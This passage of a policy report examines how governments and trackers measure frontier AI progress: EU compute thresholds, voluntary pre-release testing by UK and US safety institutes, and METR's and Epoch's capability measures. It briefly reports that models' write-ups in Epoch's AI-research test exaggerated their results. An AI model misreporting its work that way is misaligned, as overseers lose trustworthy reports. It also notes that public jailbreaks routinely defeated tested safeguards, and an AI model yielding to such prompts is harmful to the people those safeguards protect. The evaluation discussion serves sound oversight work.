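| Above 10^26 FLOP, total by year's end | 7 (3–11) | 24 (12–38) | 47 (27–81) | 81 (45–148) |
| Above 10^27 FLOP, total by year's end | 0 (0–0) | 2 (0–5) | 10 (1–20) | 27 (9–56) |
| Within a factor of ten of the largest model, new that year | 14 (7–25) | 15 (6–29) | 16 (7–31) | 15 (7–35) |

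*Median forecasts by Kumar and Manning, with 90% intervals in brackets.*

The forecast suggests that raising the EU threshold tenfold, to 10^26 FLOP, would delay growth in the number of covered models by about two years. The median forecast is 81 models above 10^26 FLOP at the end of 2028, close to the 77 expected above 10^25 FLOP at the end of 2026.

A threshold tied to the largest existing model would hold the regulator's workload roughly steady, at a median of 14 to 16 new models a year. Setting it would require a reliable compute figure for the largest training run, which developers often keep secret, as OpenAI did with GPT-4. The threshold would also stop covering older models as larger ones appeared, even if the older models had become no safer.

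The totals only approximate the number of models covered by EU law. They include some models available only outside Europe, as well as image and video generators, which the Act may not treat as general-purpose models. They also omit modified versions and some models missing from the database of notable models that Kumar and Manning used.

Early counts fitted the forecast. In April 2025 Epoch AI knew of about 30 public models above 10^25, six of them released in the previous two months, and 2 above 10^26. At that pace there would have been about 55 above 10^25 by the end of the year, more than the median forecast but inside the interval. Later figures are too poor to show whether the forecast of 77 for the end of 2026 has held up. Tech Jack Solutions' *Epoch AI May 7 Data* (2026), a brief for compliance staff, put Epoch's count at over 30 in May 2026, which is almost certainly only a minimum,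 since the count had reached 30 a year earlier. The AI Act requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it current, and a complete list would settle the question for Europe.

### The EU threshold in December 2026

The EU figure is still 10^25. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported in July 2025 that the Commission was preparing to brief member states on an update. France and Germany wanted a higher figure to reduce the burden on their own companies, and experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. In February 2026, *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026) reported that a review of the threshold was among the Commission's priorities for the year, while work on the criteria for systemic risk had become a lower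 priority. By April the Commission had still not committed to a change, and *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that tens of models were expected to pass the threshold within months.

The EU then amended the AI Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, which postponed many of the duties for high-risk systems and included a promise of adequate resources for the AI Office. The amendment did not change Article 51, Article 112 or Annex XIII.

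The Commission had a published forecast and a study written for it that recommended a specific number, and it could have acted without new legislation, so lack of information does not explain the delay very well. Capacity to measure may be necessary for a threshold that follows the trend, but here officials had enough evidence to decide and did not. A deadline in Article 51 might have helped more than another forecast.

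The Commission plainly lacks enough capacity to check what developers report. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that its evaluation unit had 36 people when its powers to enforce the rules on general-purpose models began in August 2026. If Kumar and Manning's median forecast is right, that is about one person for every two models above the threshold. In November, The Future Society and two other civil society groups pointed out in an open letter to EU leaders that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. They asked the EU to build the capacity to verify those declarations, including the compute figures, according to a summary in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

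## Government institutes and voluntary testing before release, 2023 to 2024

While legislators were choosing compute thresholds, Britain and the United States set up institutes to test models directly. Neither institute had the legal power to demand access to a model, so every test before release depended on the developer's consent.

### How the institutes began

The British institute grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, a government team announced in April 2023. According to TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025), Prime Minister Rishi Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in Downing Street that May and persuaded all three to let the taskforce test new models before release. In June the companies publicly promised early or priority access, and in November the government turned the taskforce into AISI.

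The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) set AISI the mission to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. AISI would test models, carry out safety research and pass information between companies, governments and the public. It would not regulate AI or certify any system as safe, and developers would remain responsible for their own releases. The government had put an initial £100 million into the taskforce that preceded AISI, and promised AISI yearly funding until the end of the decade as long as it could show it still needed the money. AISI had two dozen researchers by February 2024, according to its *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024). It now reports funding of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff on its website.

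The Biden administration set up the US AI Safety Institute within NIST after Executive Order 14110. Nextgov's *Lawmakers request extra $10M for NIST AI research* (2024) reported that four senators asked for $10 million to start the institute, covering staff, testing environments and research partnerships. Congress provided the money for fiscal year 2024 but cut NIST's overall budget by more than 10%, according to *Robust Funding for Federal AI Capacity* (2025), a memo from the advocacy group ARI. TIME put the British institute's budget at around ten times the American one's. The comparison is loose because Britain's £100 million was a starting sum and the American $10 million covered a single year, but the gap was certainly large.

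### Why they relied on agreements

Britain had little leverage over the companies, which were mostly American. In the summer of 2023, its officials asked for the models' weights, meaning their trained parameters. The companies refused because they had spent millions of dollars protecting the weights from theft, and because other governments would ask for them too if one received them. Officials dropped the request soon after, when they found they could run the tests they wanted through a chat interface. TIME reports that they concluded it was more important to keep the companies cooperative than to press them, since AISI could do nothing without their models.

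In the United States, Biden's order required developers to share their own test results but didn't give the new institute a right to test the models itself.

Both governments could also argue that testing was too immature to support legal duties. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes the science as too new for an outside test to certify that a model is safe. That is a good reason not to make release conditional on passing a test, but a weaker one for letting developers decide whether to give testers access, because testers can have the right to examine a model without the power to block its release.

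### Complaints about promised access

On 2 November 2023, at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, ten countries and the EU discussed testing with the leading AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. The UK government announced that "like-minded governments" would be able to test models before release. China had signed the summit's general declaration but was not included in the testing statement. The agreement was not legally binding (TechMarketView, *AI Safety Summit concludes but was it a success*, 2023).

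In April 2024 Politico reported that only Google DeepMind had shared models with AISI before release, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had failed to do so. Less than a year earlier, Anthropic had asked the US government to make outside red teaming mandatory, but it had just released Claude 3, then the most capable public model, without giving AISI time to test it. The AI Safety Newsletter's summary of the report quoted the reply of Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark: "Pre-deployment testing is a nice idea but very difficult to implement."

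Clark had a point about the difficulty, since AISI itself names rigorous testing on tight timelines as a key challenge. The 2023 promise was also vague. The two sides had negotiated its wording but not the technical details, so it is hard to say whether any company broke it. In early 2024 UK AISI announced that it had begun testing models before release. TIME later learned that one of them was Google's Gemini Ultra, in which the testers found no significant new risks.

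Access improved over the following months. In June Anthropic gave AISI a near-final version of the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and AISI shared its results with the US institute. On 29 August the US institute signed memoranda of understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the institute would receive major new models before and after public release, do joint research on evaluating and reducing risks, and suggest safety improvements to the developers. These memoranda weren't legally binding either, as Jackson (2024) noted in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*. The US centre signed further agreements in 2026.

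### Choosing a model and getting access

AISI could not test every model in 2024, so it chose those it expected to match or beat the best existing ones, using training compute as a rough guide. It acknowledged that this method could miss dangerous models.

The developer and the institute then agree on what access the testers get. With the ordinary interface, testers send text to a model on the company's servers and read its answers, as a customer would. The model may refuse dangerous requests, and a refusal doesn't show whether it could have helped. Testing a version with reduced safeguards better shows what a criminal could get out of the model after breaking them. Google DeepMind let outside testers turn its safety filters down or off. The forum post *Claude 3.5 Sonnet* inferred that Anthropic had given AISI only the shallowest access in June 2024, but its only evidence was that Anthropic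 had not mentioned anything deeper.

Some models, including OpenAI's o1, work through a problem in text before they answer. Testers who can read this reasoning can often see why a model failed and whether a small change to the set-up would have helped. The two institutes did not report whether they could read o1's reasoning.

Access to a model's weights would give testers the most freedom. They could retrain the model for a particular task, or run it on secure government computers to check its knowledge of classified subjects such as nuclear weapons. Without the weights, they have to test the model on the company's machines, where its staff might watch. In a compromise with British officials, the companies agreed to keep no logs of AISI's tests and not to make individual testers identify themselves.

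Time for testing before release is usually short, and AISI planned its tests in three tiers. Automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks with checking and reporting. If the results suggest a worrying increase in capability over earlier models, AISI adds one to two weeks of work by hand, including attempts to find new ways around the safeguards. For a large increase, it may bring in outside specialists or measure how much a model helps people with a task, which can take several more weeks.

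### Tasks, elicitation and baselines

In their two joint tests of 2024, the institutes tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release on 22 October and OpenAI's o1 before its release on 5 December. In both cases they disclosed only that they had "a limited period of access".

Much of the testing concerned hacking. AISI used 47 challenges in which the model had to find a string of characters hidden in a target computer system. Experts rated the challenges by difficulty, from "technical non-expert" upwards. AISI and outside specialists had written 32 of them privately, which made it less likely that the model had seen the answers in training. The US institute used 40 public challenges from hacking competitions. It also set multiple-choice questions about practical biology and tasks in which the model had to improve another AI model.

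For the hacking and programming tasks, testers turned the model into an agent by giving it a task and a set of software tools. They ran the command it proposed, fed the result back, and repeated this until it succeeded or ran out of steps. The model had ten attempts at each US hacking challenge, with up to 100 messages per attempt. The main score was the share of challenges it solved at least once.

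Getting the full ability out of a model takes extra work, known as elicitation. Staff first ran practice tasks, read the logs and fixed whatever was holding the model back before running the full set. Elicitation can make a large difference. Without tools, the upgraded Claude scored well below human experts on questions about DNA and protein sequences. When the US institute gave it a programming tool with biology software, it scored slightly above them.

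The early version of o1 often made mistakes in using tools and formatting its output. Some of these problems remained after a complete run, so staff made more fixes and ran everything again. AISI still did not have enough time to estimate the upper limit of o1's hacking ability. The limit on messages may also have constrained o1 more than Claude. Cutting Claude's limit from 100 messages to 50 lowered its success rate by less than one percentage point, while o1 was still solving new challenges as it used more messages.

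To interpret the scores, the institutes ran older models on the same tasks and used human results where they had them. For the competition challenges, they compared the models with the fastest human team. Neither Claude nor o1 solved any challenge that had taken that team more than 75 minutes.

AISI's staff also helped Claude manually with tasks it had failed, to see how much help it needed. In one case Claude consistently found two of three security flaws but could not exploit the hardest one, even with hints. This shows what a model might do for a skilled user, which an automated score can miss. The US institute could also draw on government specialists. For the o1 test, experts from the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency read the model's hacking attempts and judged how realistic the challenges were.

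### What the testers found and published

The most worrying result in NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* was that publicly known jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into answering forbidden requests) usually defeated the version of Claude's safeguards that the US institute tested. The UK's AISI could also routinely get past them. Both institutes noted that other companies' models had the same weakness.

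The o1 test didn't cover safeguards, and the version the institutes received lacked some of the protections planned for release. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* concluded that o1 performed about as well as earlier models overall but was better at hacking challenges involving cryptography. The model solved every public challenge that any earlier model solved, and three more.

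The developers received the findings before release, but the public didn't get them until four weeks after Claude's launch and 13 days after o1's. AISI withheld its biology results for both models, and it keeps the details of its methods confidential so that nobody can train a model to pass. The *o1 system card* (2024), OpenAI's safety report on the model, mentioned the government tests but left out their results. For other models, AISI often didn't disclose what it had found or whether the companies had acted on it. By January 2025 it had tested 16 models, including at least three before their launch.

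### What a regulator could learn about the trend

In their reports on Claude 3.5 Sonnet (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024) and o1 (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024), the institutes warned against using their comparisons to follow progress, as a regulator might have done by putting the two sets of scores side by side. The second test included the upgraded Claude again as a comparison, and its scores in the two reports illustrate the reason for the warning.

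| Test | Claude, November report | Claude again, December report | o1, December report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public hacking challenges (US) | 32.5% | 35% | 45% |
| Hacking, non-expert level (UK) | 90% | 90% | 79% |
| Hacking, apprentice level (UK) | 36% | 46% | 36% |
| Improving AI models (US) | 57% | 49% | 48% |
| Software engineering (UK) | 66% | 67% | 50% |

*Scores for the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. The summary in the o1 report gives o1 46% at apprentice level, but the body of the report and NIST's summary give 36%.*

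On the task of improving AI models, o1 and Claude were about level in December, at 48% and 49%. But Claude had scored 57% in November, so a regulator comparing that score with o1's would have seen a decline. Between the two tests, the US institute had changed the set-up, including the number of attempts and the limit on messages. Older models' scores fell even further. The first Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, the better of which had scored 48% in November, scored 30% and 24% in December.

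Small numbers of tasks add more uncertainty. AISI had only 13 or 14 apprentice-level challenges, so one extra success raised the score by seven or eight percentage points. On the public challenges, o1 led by ten points, not much more than the standard error of about eight points on each score. That error mostly reflects which challenges were in the set. Since every model faced the same ones, the fact that o1 solved every challenge the older models solved is better evidence of progress than the percentages.

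The lower-level tests were also about to become too easy. Claude already solved 90% of the non-expert challenges, and AISI had only a few challenges at the two levels above apprentice and none at the level of a nation state's hackers.

UK AISI accepted that it would have to repeat its tests to track capabilities over time, and had already tried this on a small scale. Its researchers gave 101 microbiology questions to language models from 2021 to 2023, and accuracy rose from about 5% to 60%. AISI also runs its automated tests on public models from time to time to keep its comparisons current. Much of this work needs no special agreement, because anyone can use a released model. Early access mainly gives a regulator following the trend a few weeks' warning and, if the developer agrees, a chance to test the model without its safeguards.

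AISI's three tiers of testing suit sudden jumps better than gradual growth. AISI examines a new model more closely only if it appears to have more dangerous capabilities than the best earlier model. A series of modest improvements might never trigger that closer look, even if together they amounted to a large change. AISI said it was working to fix this by setting capability thresholds and deciding in advance which test results would show that a model had crossed them.

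International cooperation could make the measurements easier to compare. The British and American institutes signed an agreement on joint testing in 2024. That November, the United States hosted the first meeting of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco. The network's founding members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. The American, British and Singaporean institutes led a trial in which members jointly tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Meta had already published the model's weights, so members didn't need the company to grant them access.

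The network gave its members no power over developers. The US agreements of 2024 covered two companies and tied access to a model's public release. The published terms gave the institute no clear right to access a model that a company used only internally, for example to speed up its own research. A regulator relying on these tests could mistake a delay in releasing models for a slowdown in progress. In August 2026 Britain's AI minister was still defending voluntary testing, though he did not rule out a law, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*.

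## Independent trackers and the claim of a slowdown in 2025

In August 2025 many commentators, including a White House adviser, concluded that AI had stopped improving. The government institutes could do little to confirm or correct this claim, because they had warned readers not to track progress by comparing their test reports, and AISI had not yet published trend figures. The useful evidence came from independent trackers such as METR and Epoch AI.

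### The claim that progress had stalled

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August, more than two years after GPT-4. The launch went badly enough that the company brought back an older model. In his New Yorker column *What if A.I. Doesn’t Get Much Better Than This?*, Newport treated the release as another sign that language models had stalled.

David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, made a narrower claim in a post on X, which Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025) reprinted. "Doomer narratives were wrong", Sacks wrote, because they had predicted that the leading model would improve itself and leave its rivals behind. He argued that the best models instead had similar benchmark scores, companies kept overtaking one another, and models were specialising. He acknowledged that models were still improving strongly, but dismissed predictions of mass job loss. *Trump’s AI czar plants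 flag in ‘doomer’ debate* (Lichtenberg, 2025) reported his view that humans were still in control.

The claim helped the case against regulation, because a law written for far more capable systems is hard to justify if nobody expects those systems soon. Transformer's *GPT-5’s botched launch has serious consequences* predicted that policymakers would accept the claim and lose interest in preparing for transformative AI. The Trump administration already gave AI regulation a lower priority than Biden's had. But Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI’s ChatGPT-5 Rollout Disaster Ruined My Faith in AGI* used the same launch to argue for more regulation, on the grounds that a company that couldn't manage a product launch shouldn't be trusted with anything more powerful.

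Critics of the slowdown claim objected to the comparison behind it. Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt* argued that people should have been comparing GPT-5 with GPT-4 instead of with competitors only a few months old. Dean Ball, a policy analyst whom the blogger thezvi quoted in *GPT-5*, thought models had improved more between April 2024 and April 2025 than between GPT-3 and GPT-4. Transformer pointed to METR's graph of time horizons.

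### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) presented the first version of the graph, which was based on 170 tasks. Sixty-six of them take a person between 1 and 30 seconds, such as choosing which of four files is a shell script. Another 97 take between a minute and 30 hours, such as fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation (about nine minutes) or speeding up a program that tests trading strategies (about eight hours). The other seven are machine learning research problems that take eight hours each. METR has since enlarged the set to 228 tasks.

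To find out how long the tasks take, METR paid professionals with about five years' experience to attempt them. They made more than 800 timed attempts, totalling 2,529 hours. Only successful attempts count towards a task's length, and on the longer tasks barely half succeeded. METR combines the successful times with a geometric mean, so attempts of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours, compared with an ordinary average of two and a half. The researchers had to estimate the length of 21 tasks themselves.

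Each model then attempted each task about eight times. METR marked every attempt as a pass or a fail, using typical human performance as the pass mark where a task had a graded score. It also gave less weight to tasks from large groups of similar ones, so that no single kind of problem would dominate the results.

METR then fits each model's success curve by logistic regression on the logarithm of task length, so going from one hour to two counts as the same step as going from two to four. The curve gives the 50% horizon *h*, where it crosses one half, and also the horizon at 80% success:

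80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

β is again the steepness of the curve. In the first results, 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, and a factor of five corresponds to a β of about 0.86. For Claude Opus 4.6 the factor was about ten, which corresponds to a much flatter curve, with a β of about 0.6.

Kwa and colleagues then fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the horizons against release dates. The 50% horizon had doubled every 207 days since 2019 (95% confidence interval: 166 to 240 days), and the 80% horizon every 204 days. The confidence interval for the doubling time is much narrower than the one around any single model's horizon, because most of the error is common to all the models. If METR chose tasks that are easy for AI, every model's horizon would be too long, but the slope would hardly change.

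### How Epoch combines benchmarks

Epoch AI launched its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) a few months after GPT-5 came out. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) designed the method, described in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, to address the difficulty of comparing models from different years. An old benchmark can't distinguish between new models, because they all score close to 100%, and old models all score close to zero on a new one. Often, no single benchmark has been used to test models from different years.

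The method assumes that a model's score on a benchmark depends on the model's ability C and the benchmark's difficulty D:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

When ability equals difficulty, the model scores 50%. The slope α sets how quickly scores rise as ability increases. Ho and colleagues estimated all the abilities, difficulties and slopes together from 1,324 scores by 179 models on 38 benchmarks, choosing the values that brought the predicted scores closest to the real ones. Scores depend on ability and difficulty only through the difference between them, so the zero point is arbitrary. They set it at the difficulty of WinoGrande, a test of common-sense language understanding.

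In a hypothetical example with three models and two benchmarks, both slopes are 1 and the easy benchmark has a difficulty of 0.

| Model | Easy benchmark | Hard benchmark | Estimated ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 73% | not tested | 1 |
| Middle model | 88% | 27% | 2 |
| New model | not tested | 73% | 4 |

A score of 73% means ability exceeds difficulty by 1, so the old model's ability is 1. The middle model's 88% on the easy benchmark gives it an ability of 2. Its 27% on the hard benchmark means its ability is 1 below that benchmark's difficulty, so the difficulty is 3. The new model scored 73% on the hard benchmark, so its ability is 4. The method puts the old and new models three units apart, even though they have the same score and no test in common.

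That result depends entirely on the middle model. If it had scored 38% on the hard benchmark, the benchmark's difficulty would be 2.5 and the new model's ability 3.5, even though the new model itself was the same. Epoch's real data contain many such links, but new results still shift the scores of older models.

The published index rescales these abilities so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Epoch AI explains that only the differences between scores are meaningful. A model needs results on at least four benchmarks to be included. According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers evaluate AI, the index uses a model's best result on each benchmark across different settings.

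Ho and colleagues also compared their estimates with METR's. Their conversion formula implies that horizons become about 7.6 times as long with a gain of 0.55 units of ability, which is a year's progress at the frontier. The formula puts GPT-4 at just under 4 minutes, close to METR's figure of 4, and GPT-5 at about 3 hours, compared with METR's 2 hours 17 minutes. The two methods gave similar answers despite being quite different, but Ho and colleagues had fitted the formula to METR's data.

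### What the trackers showed

GPT-5's time horizon roughly fit the growth rate of the previous six years. On Epoch AI's index, GPT-5 was almost exactly on the trend for models that reason step by step before answering.

| New record on the index | Release date | Score | Trend on that date |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 16 April 2025 | 147.1 | 145.7 |
| o3-pro | 10 June 2025 | 147.5 | 147.8 |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 150.0 | 150.1 |
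| GPT-5 Pro | 7 October 2025 | 150.3 | 152.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 153.1 | 154.1 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 11 December 2025 | 155.1 | 155.0 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 23 April 2026 | 161.7 | 160.1 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | 162.5 | 162.0 |

*Selected records, using Epoch's scores as of 1 September 2026.*

Epoch fitted this trend to records set between September 2024 and June 2026, so nobody could have consulted it in August 2025. The trend's 90% prediction interval on the day GPT-5 was released runs from 147.4 to 153.5. A model no better than o3-pro would have fallen inside that interval, so GPT-5 alone could not have shown that progress had slowed, even if it had been much weaker.

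The case for a slowdown was stronger that autumn. In the three months after GPT-5, the record rose by only 0.3 points, when the trend implied a gain of about 3.5. Gemini 3 Pro then closed most of the gap, and GPT-5.2 Pro brought the record back to the trend by mid-December.

Progress had sped up well before GPT-5. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the index began rising 90% faster in April 2024, and that METR's measure began growing 40% faster that October. The frontier has since gained about 14 points a year on the index, compared with 6 for earlier models that did not reason at length. Ball's two jumps are about the same size according to the figures in that analysis. The jump from GPT-4 Turbo to o3 was about 20 points, and the jump from InstructGPT, a refined version of GPT-3, to GPT-4 was about 21, although the InstructGPT estimate is very uncertain.

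Sacks was right that the leading models were close together. Ho and colleagues found the top ten within about 0.2 units of each other, or roughly four months of progress. But fast progress by several companies would also produce frequent changes of leader. GPT-4 led the index for about a year during the slower period, and Epoch AI found that no later model has led for much more than three months.

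By November 2026 the record ECI score had reached 174, about six points above the trend, with Claude Fable 5.2, according to the educational site Globaia. METR's series has nearly stopped. Its latest frontier measurement, for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, was at least 16 hours, the longest its tasks can reliably measure, and METR's page lists no update after May 2026. From 2023 to that measurement, time horizons doubled every 129 days. This agrees with the ECI. At the index's launch, a five-point gain corresponded roughly to a doubling of the time horizon, so 14 points a year implies a doubling about every 130 days.

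### How forecasters did

In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts. Superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting contests, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts came closer but were still too cautious, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the two companies had passed that by July.

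Todd had also been too cautious. He predicted that the best score on FrontierMath, Epoch's benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, would reach 32% by the end of 2026, but by his own count, models had reached 94% by September. Cotra's median forecast was that the longest time horizon METR measured would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, and the record was already around 17 hours in April.

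These forecasting errors are a reason for governments to measure progress instead of relying on panels of experts. If a legislature had asked most forecasters in 2025 how soon its thresholds would need revising, it would probably have scheduled the review too late.

### Weaknesses in the measurements

FrontierMath is now nearly useless for comparing the best models, less than two years after its best scores were below 2%. Leading benchmarks often saturate within two years, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report drafted mainly by language models under human direction. Saturation affects the ECI less than it affects a single benchmark, because Epoch can add harder tests. But Ho and colleagues warn that a new benchmark's difficulty is hard to estimate while nearly every model fails it, and the newest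 benchmarks are the ones that separate the newest models.

METR can't easily extend its series in the same way, because it needs to know how long each new task takes a human. The existing times are rough. METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts are within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates are within a factor of four. METR has probably overestimated the length of the tasks it rates longest, which would inflate the horizons of the best models. Correcting for this might lower those horizons by about 30%, though METR could not rule out any reduction from zero to 60%.

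The choice of curve also affects the estimated horizon. When METR altered Claude Opus 4.6's results so that the model passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were better. A few careless failures on easy tasks had flattened the original curve, which lengthened the estimated horizon. METR also found that giving every model's curve the same slope predicted results on unseen tasks better than its standard method. Nguyen and Fithian started from that version and improved the predictions further by letting difficulty rise unevenly with task length.

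Both trackers measure a limited kind of work. Kwa and colleagues tested models on real changes to METR's own software and found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. The models' success matched what the contractors' times predicted, so a two-hour horizon is closer to two hours of work for a newcomer than for an experienced employee. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) points out that developers' training methods work best on tasks with automatic scoring, like METR's. METR has found similar exponential trends in other fields, though at very different levels. Models also do much worse when people judge the whole result than when it is scored automatically.

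#### Access and money

Trackers can usually test only what developers offer them. Anthropic gave Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, early access to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. The public model passed some sensitive questions to the older Claude Opus 4.8. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that this happened on about 8% of the tasks in its Intelligence Index, so Fable 5's score partly reflected Opus 4.8's answers. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that evaluators disagreed about whether to count such answers. None of them could independently test Claude Mythos 5, the version without the added safeguards, because Anthropic had not released it publicly. A regulator worried about cyberattacks or biological weapons would care most about that version.

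Developers also pay for some of the measuring. Google DeepMind funded the research behind the ECI, and two of its employees co-wrote the paper. The best-known case is FrontierMath, a benchmark that OpenAI paid for. OpenAI had access to most of the problems and solutions, and had agreed only verbally not to train on them. Epoch disclosed the funding only in December 2024, when OpenAI announced a record score for o3, and some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about it. Epoch's contract had prevented earlier disclosure, and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch later admitted that Epoch should have insisted on more openness.

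There is no evidence that the money changed either result, and Epoch publishes the code for the ECI, so others can check the calculation. Funding from developers is a bigger problem for a legal measure than for a research project, because the law may bind the company that pays for the test.

#### Changing scales

Artificial Analysis gave Claude Fable 5 a score of 64.9 on its index in June 2026. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that Claude Opus 5 took first place on the same index in July with only 61, so the scale had apparently changed. Globaia stopped using the index for its historical chart in November because only the newest models had been re-scored for the latest version. Epoch recalculates all its scores together, which keeps them comparable but changes the scores of older models. Claude Opus 4.5 had 150.0 points in the data from September 2026, while Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.5*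 page later listed it at 152.

Stanford's AI Index is broader and better suited to showing how AI is spreading through the economy, but it comes out once a year. Its 2026 edition covered four tests of AI agents on which the best models' scores had risen from between 1% and 20% in 2024 to between 66% and 93%. When scores rise this quickly, an annual report can miss almost the whole rise. Sarma and colleagues concluded that annual assessments would be too slow if transformative AI arrives in the late 2020s.

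### AI's contribution to AI research

Sarma and colleagues consider the automation of AI research the most important early sign of rapid capability gains. Neither METR's time horizon nor the ECI measures this automation directly, and most of the evidence about it is inside the AI labs.

METR (2026) found that the section on AI research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, which METR considered weak evidence because of its small sample and question framing. METR's assessment that October was more thorough. According to Globaia's summary, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI had caused about 80% of the speed-up. On Anthropic's own version of the ECI, the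 yearly gain in its models' scores had risen from 15 points to 29. The acceleration fell to 1.4 times when METR included other companies' models. Anthropic's redactions kept outsiders from checking most of the strongest evidence.

Epoch ran a more direct test, reported in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026). It asked models to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently developed and the models had not seen. After experiments costing thousands of dollars, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both models' write-ups exaggerated their results. Two newer models did better, but they had prior knowledge of the method.

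The two findings are compatible, since an assistant can make researchers much faster without being able to replace them. But a regulatory trigger based on Epoch's test would have been far from firing in October 2026, while one based on METR's estimate might already have fired. An outsider can repeat a test like Epoch's on any public model, whereas METR needed Anthropic's internal data and interviews with its staff for its estimate.

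### Whether a law could rest on these measures

The autumn of 2025 is a useful test of rules that relax when progress slows. Suppose a law had suspended some safety duties whenever the ECI's record rose by less than one point in three months. On Epoch's later figures, that law would have suspended the duties in early November, just before the record rose by nearly five points by mid-December. A rule based on the previous twelve months would have left the duties in place, because the record had risen by almost 14 points over that period. A long window avoids mistaking a brief pause for a slowdown, but it also delays the response to a real acceleration.

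Officials would also have to fix the method in advance. Claude Opus 4.5's score moved by two points without any change to the model, when a one-point difference would have decided whether the duties applied. A statute could specify a frozen version of the index, but that version would gradually saturate. It could instead follow whatever version Epoch publishes, but then a private organisation could change the law's effect by adding a benchmark. The government would need at least a contract that guarantees continued publication, notice of changes and a period in which the old and new versions run side by side, none of which METR promises or is obliged to promise.

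Given these problems, the trackers are good enough to start a review but not to impose or remove a duty automatically. Sarma and colleagues propose that governments reconsider their plans when, for example, AI can complete software projects lasting several weeks or automates more than half of AI research. The ECI could also trigger a review whenever a new record exceeded the 90% prediction interval. For November 2026, the top of that interval ran from 173.7 to 174.7. Claude Fable 5.2 had 173 or 174 points, depending on the source, so whether the rule applied would have depended on the release date and the rounding. That would matter little if a review only meant a few weeks of extra work for officials, but a developer facing a costly legal duty would have good grounds to challenge it.

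A government that wanted a stronger trigger could use the public trackers to decide when to run its own tests for the danger the law addresses. It would need access to unreleased models and private tasks that no developer had paid for or seen. Developers have also begun to suggest metrics, including perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, but the companies would still supply the figures.

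## The dispute over whether evidence must come before rules, 2024 to 2026

By late 2025 the public trackers could show that AI was improving quickly, but not how dangerous any particular model was. Legislators had to decide whether to write rules based on this evidence or wait for better evidence. The question had already divided California in 2024, when Governor Newsom called for empirical evidence in his veto of SB 1047. Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress from California had told him there was little scientific evidence that advanced models caused mass casualties. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) collected these and similar statements to argue against them.

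### The case for measuring first

Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, wanted no new rules for AI until people understood its marginal risk, meaning the danger it adds to that of existing computer systems. In *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2024), Rishi Bommasani and sixteen other researchers asked for a high standard of evidence only where a policy was "highly committal".

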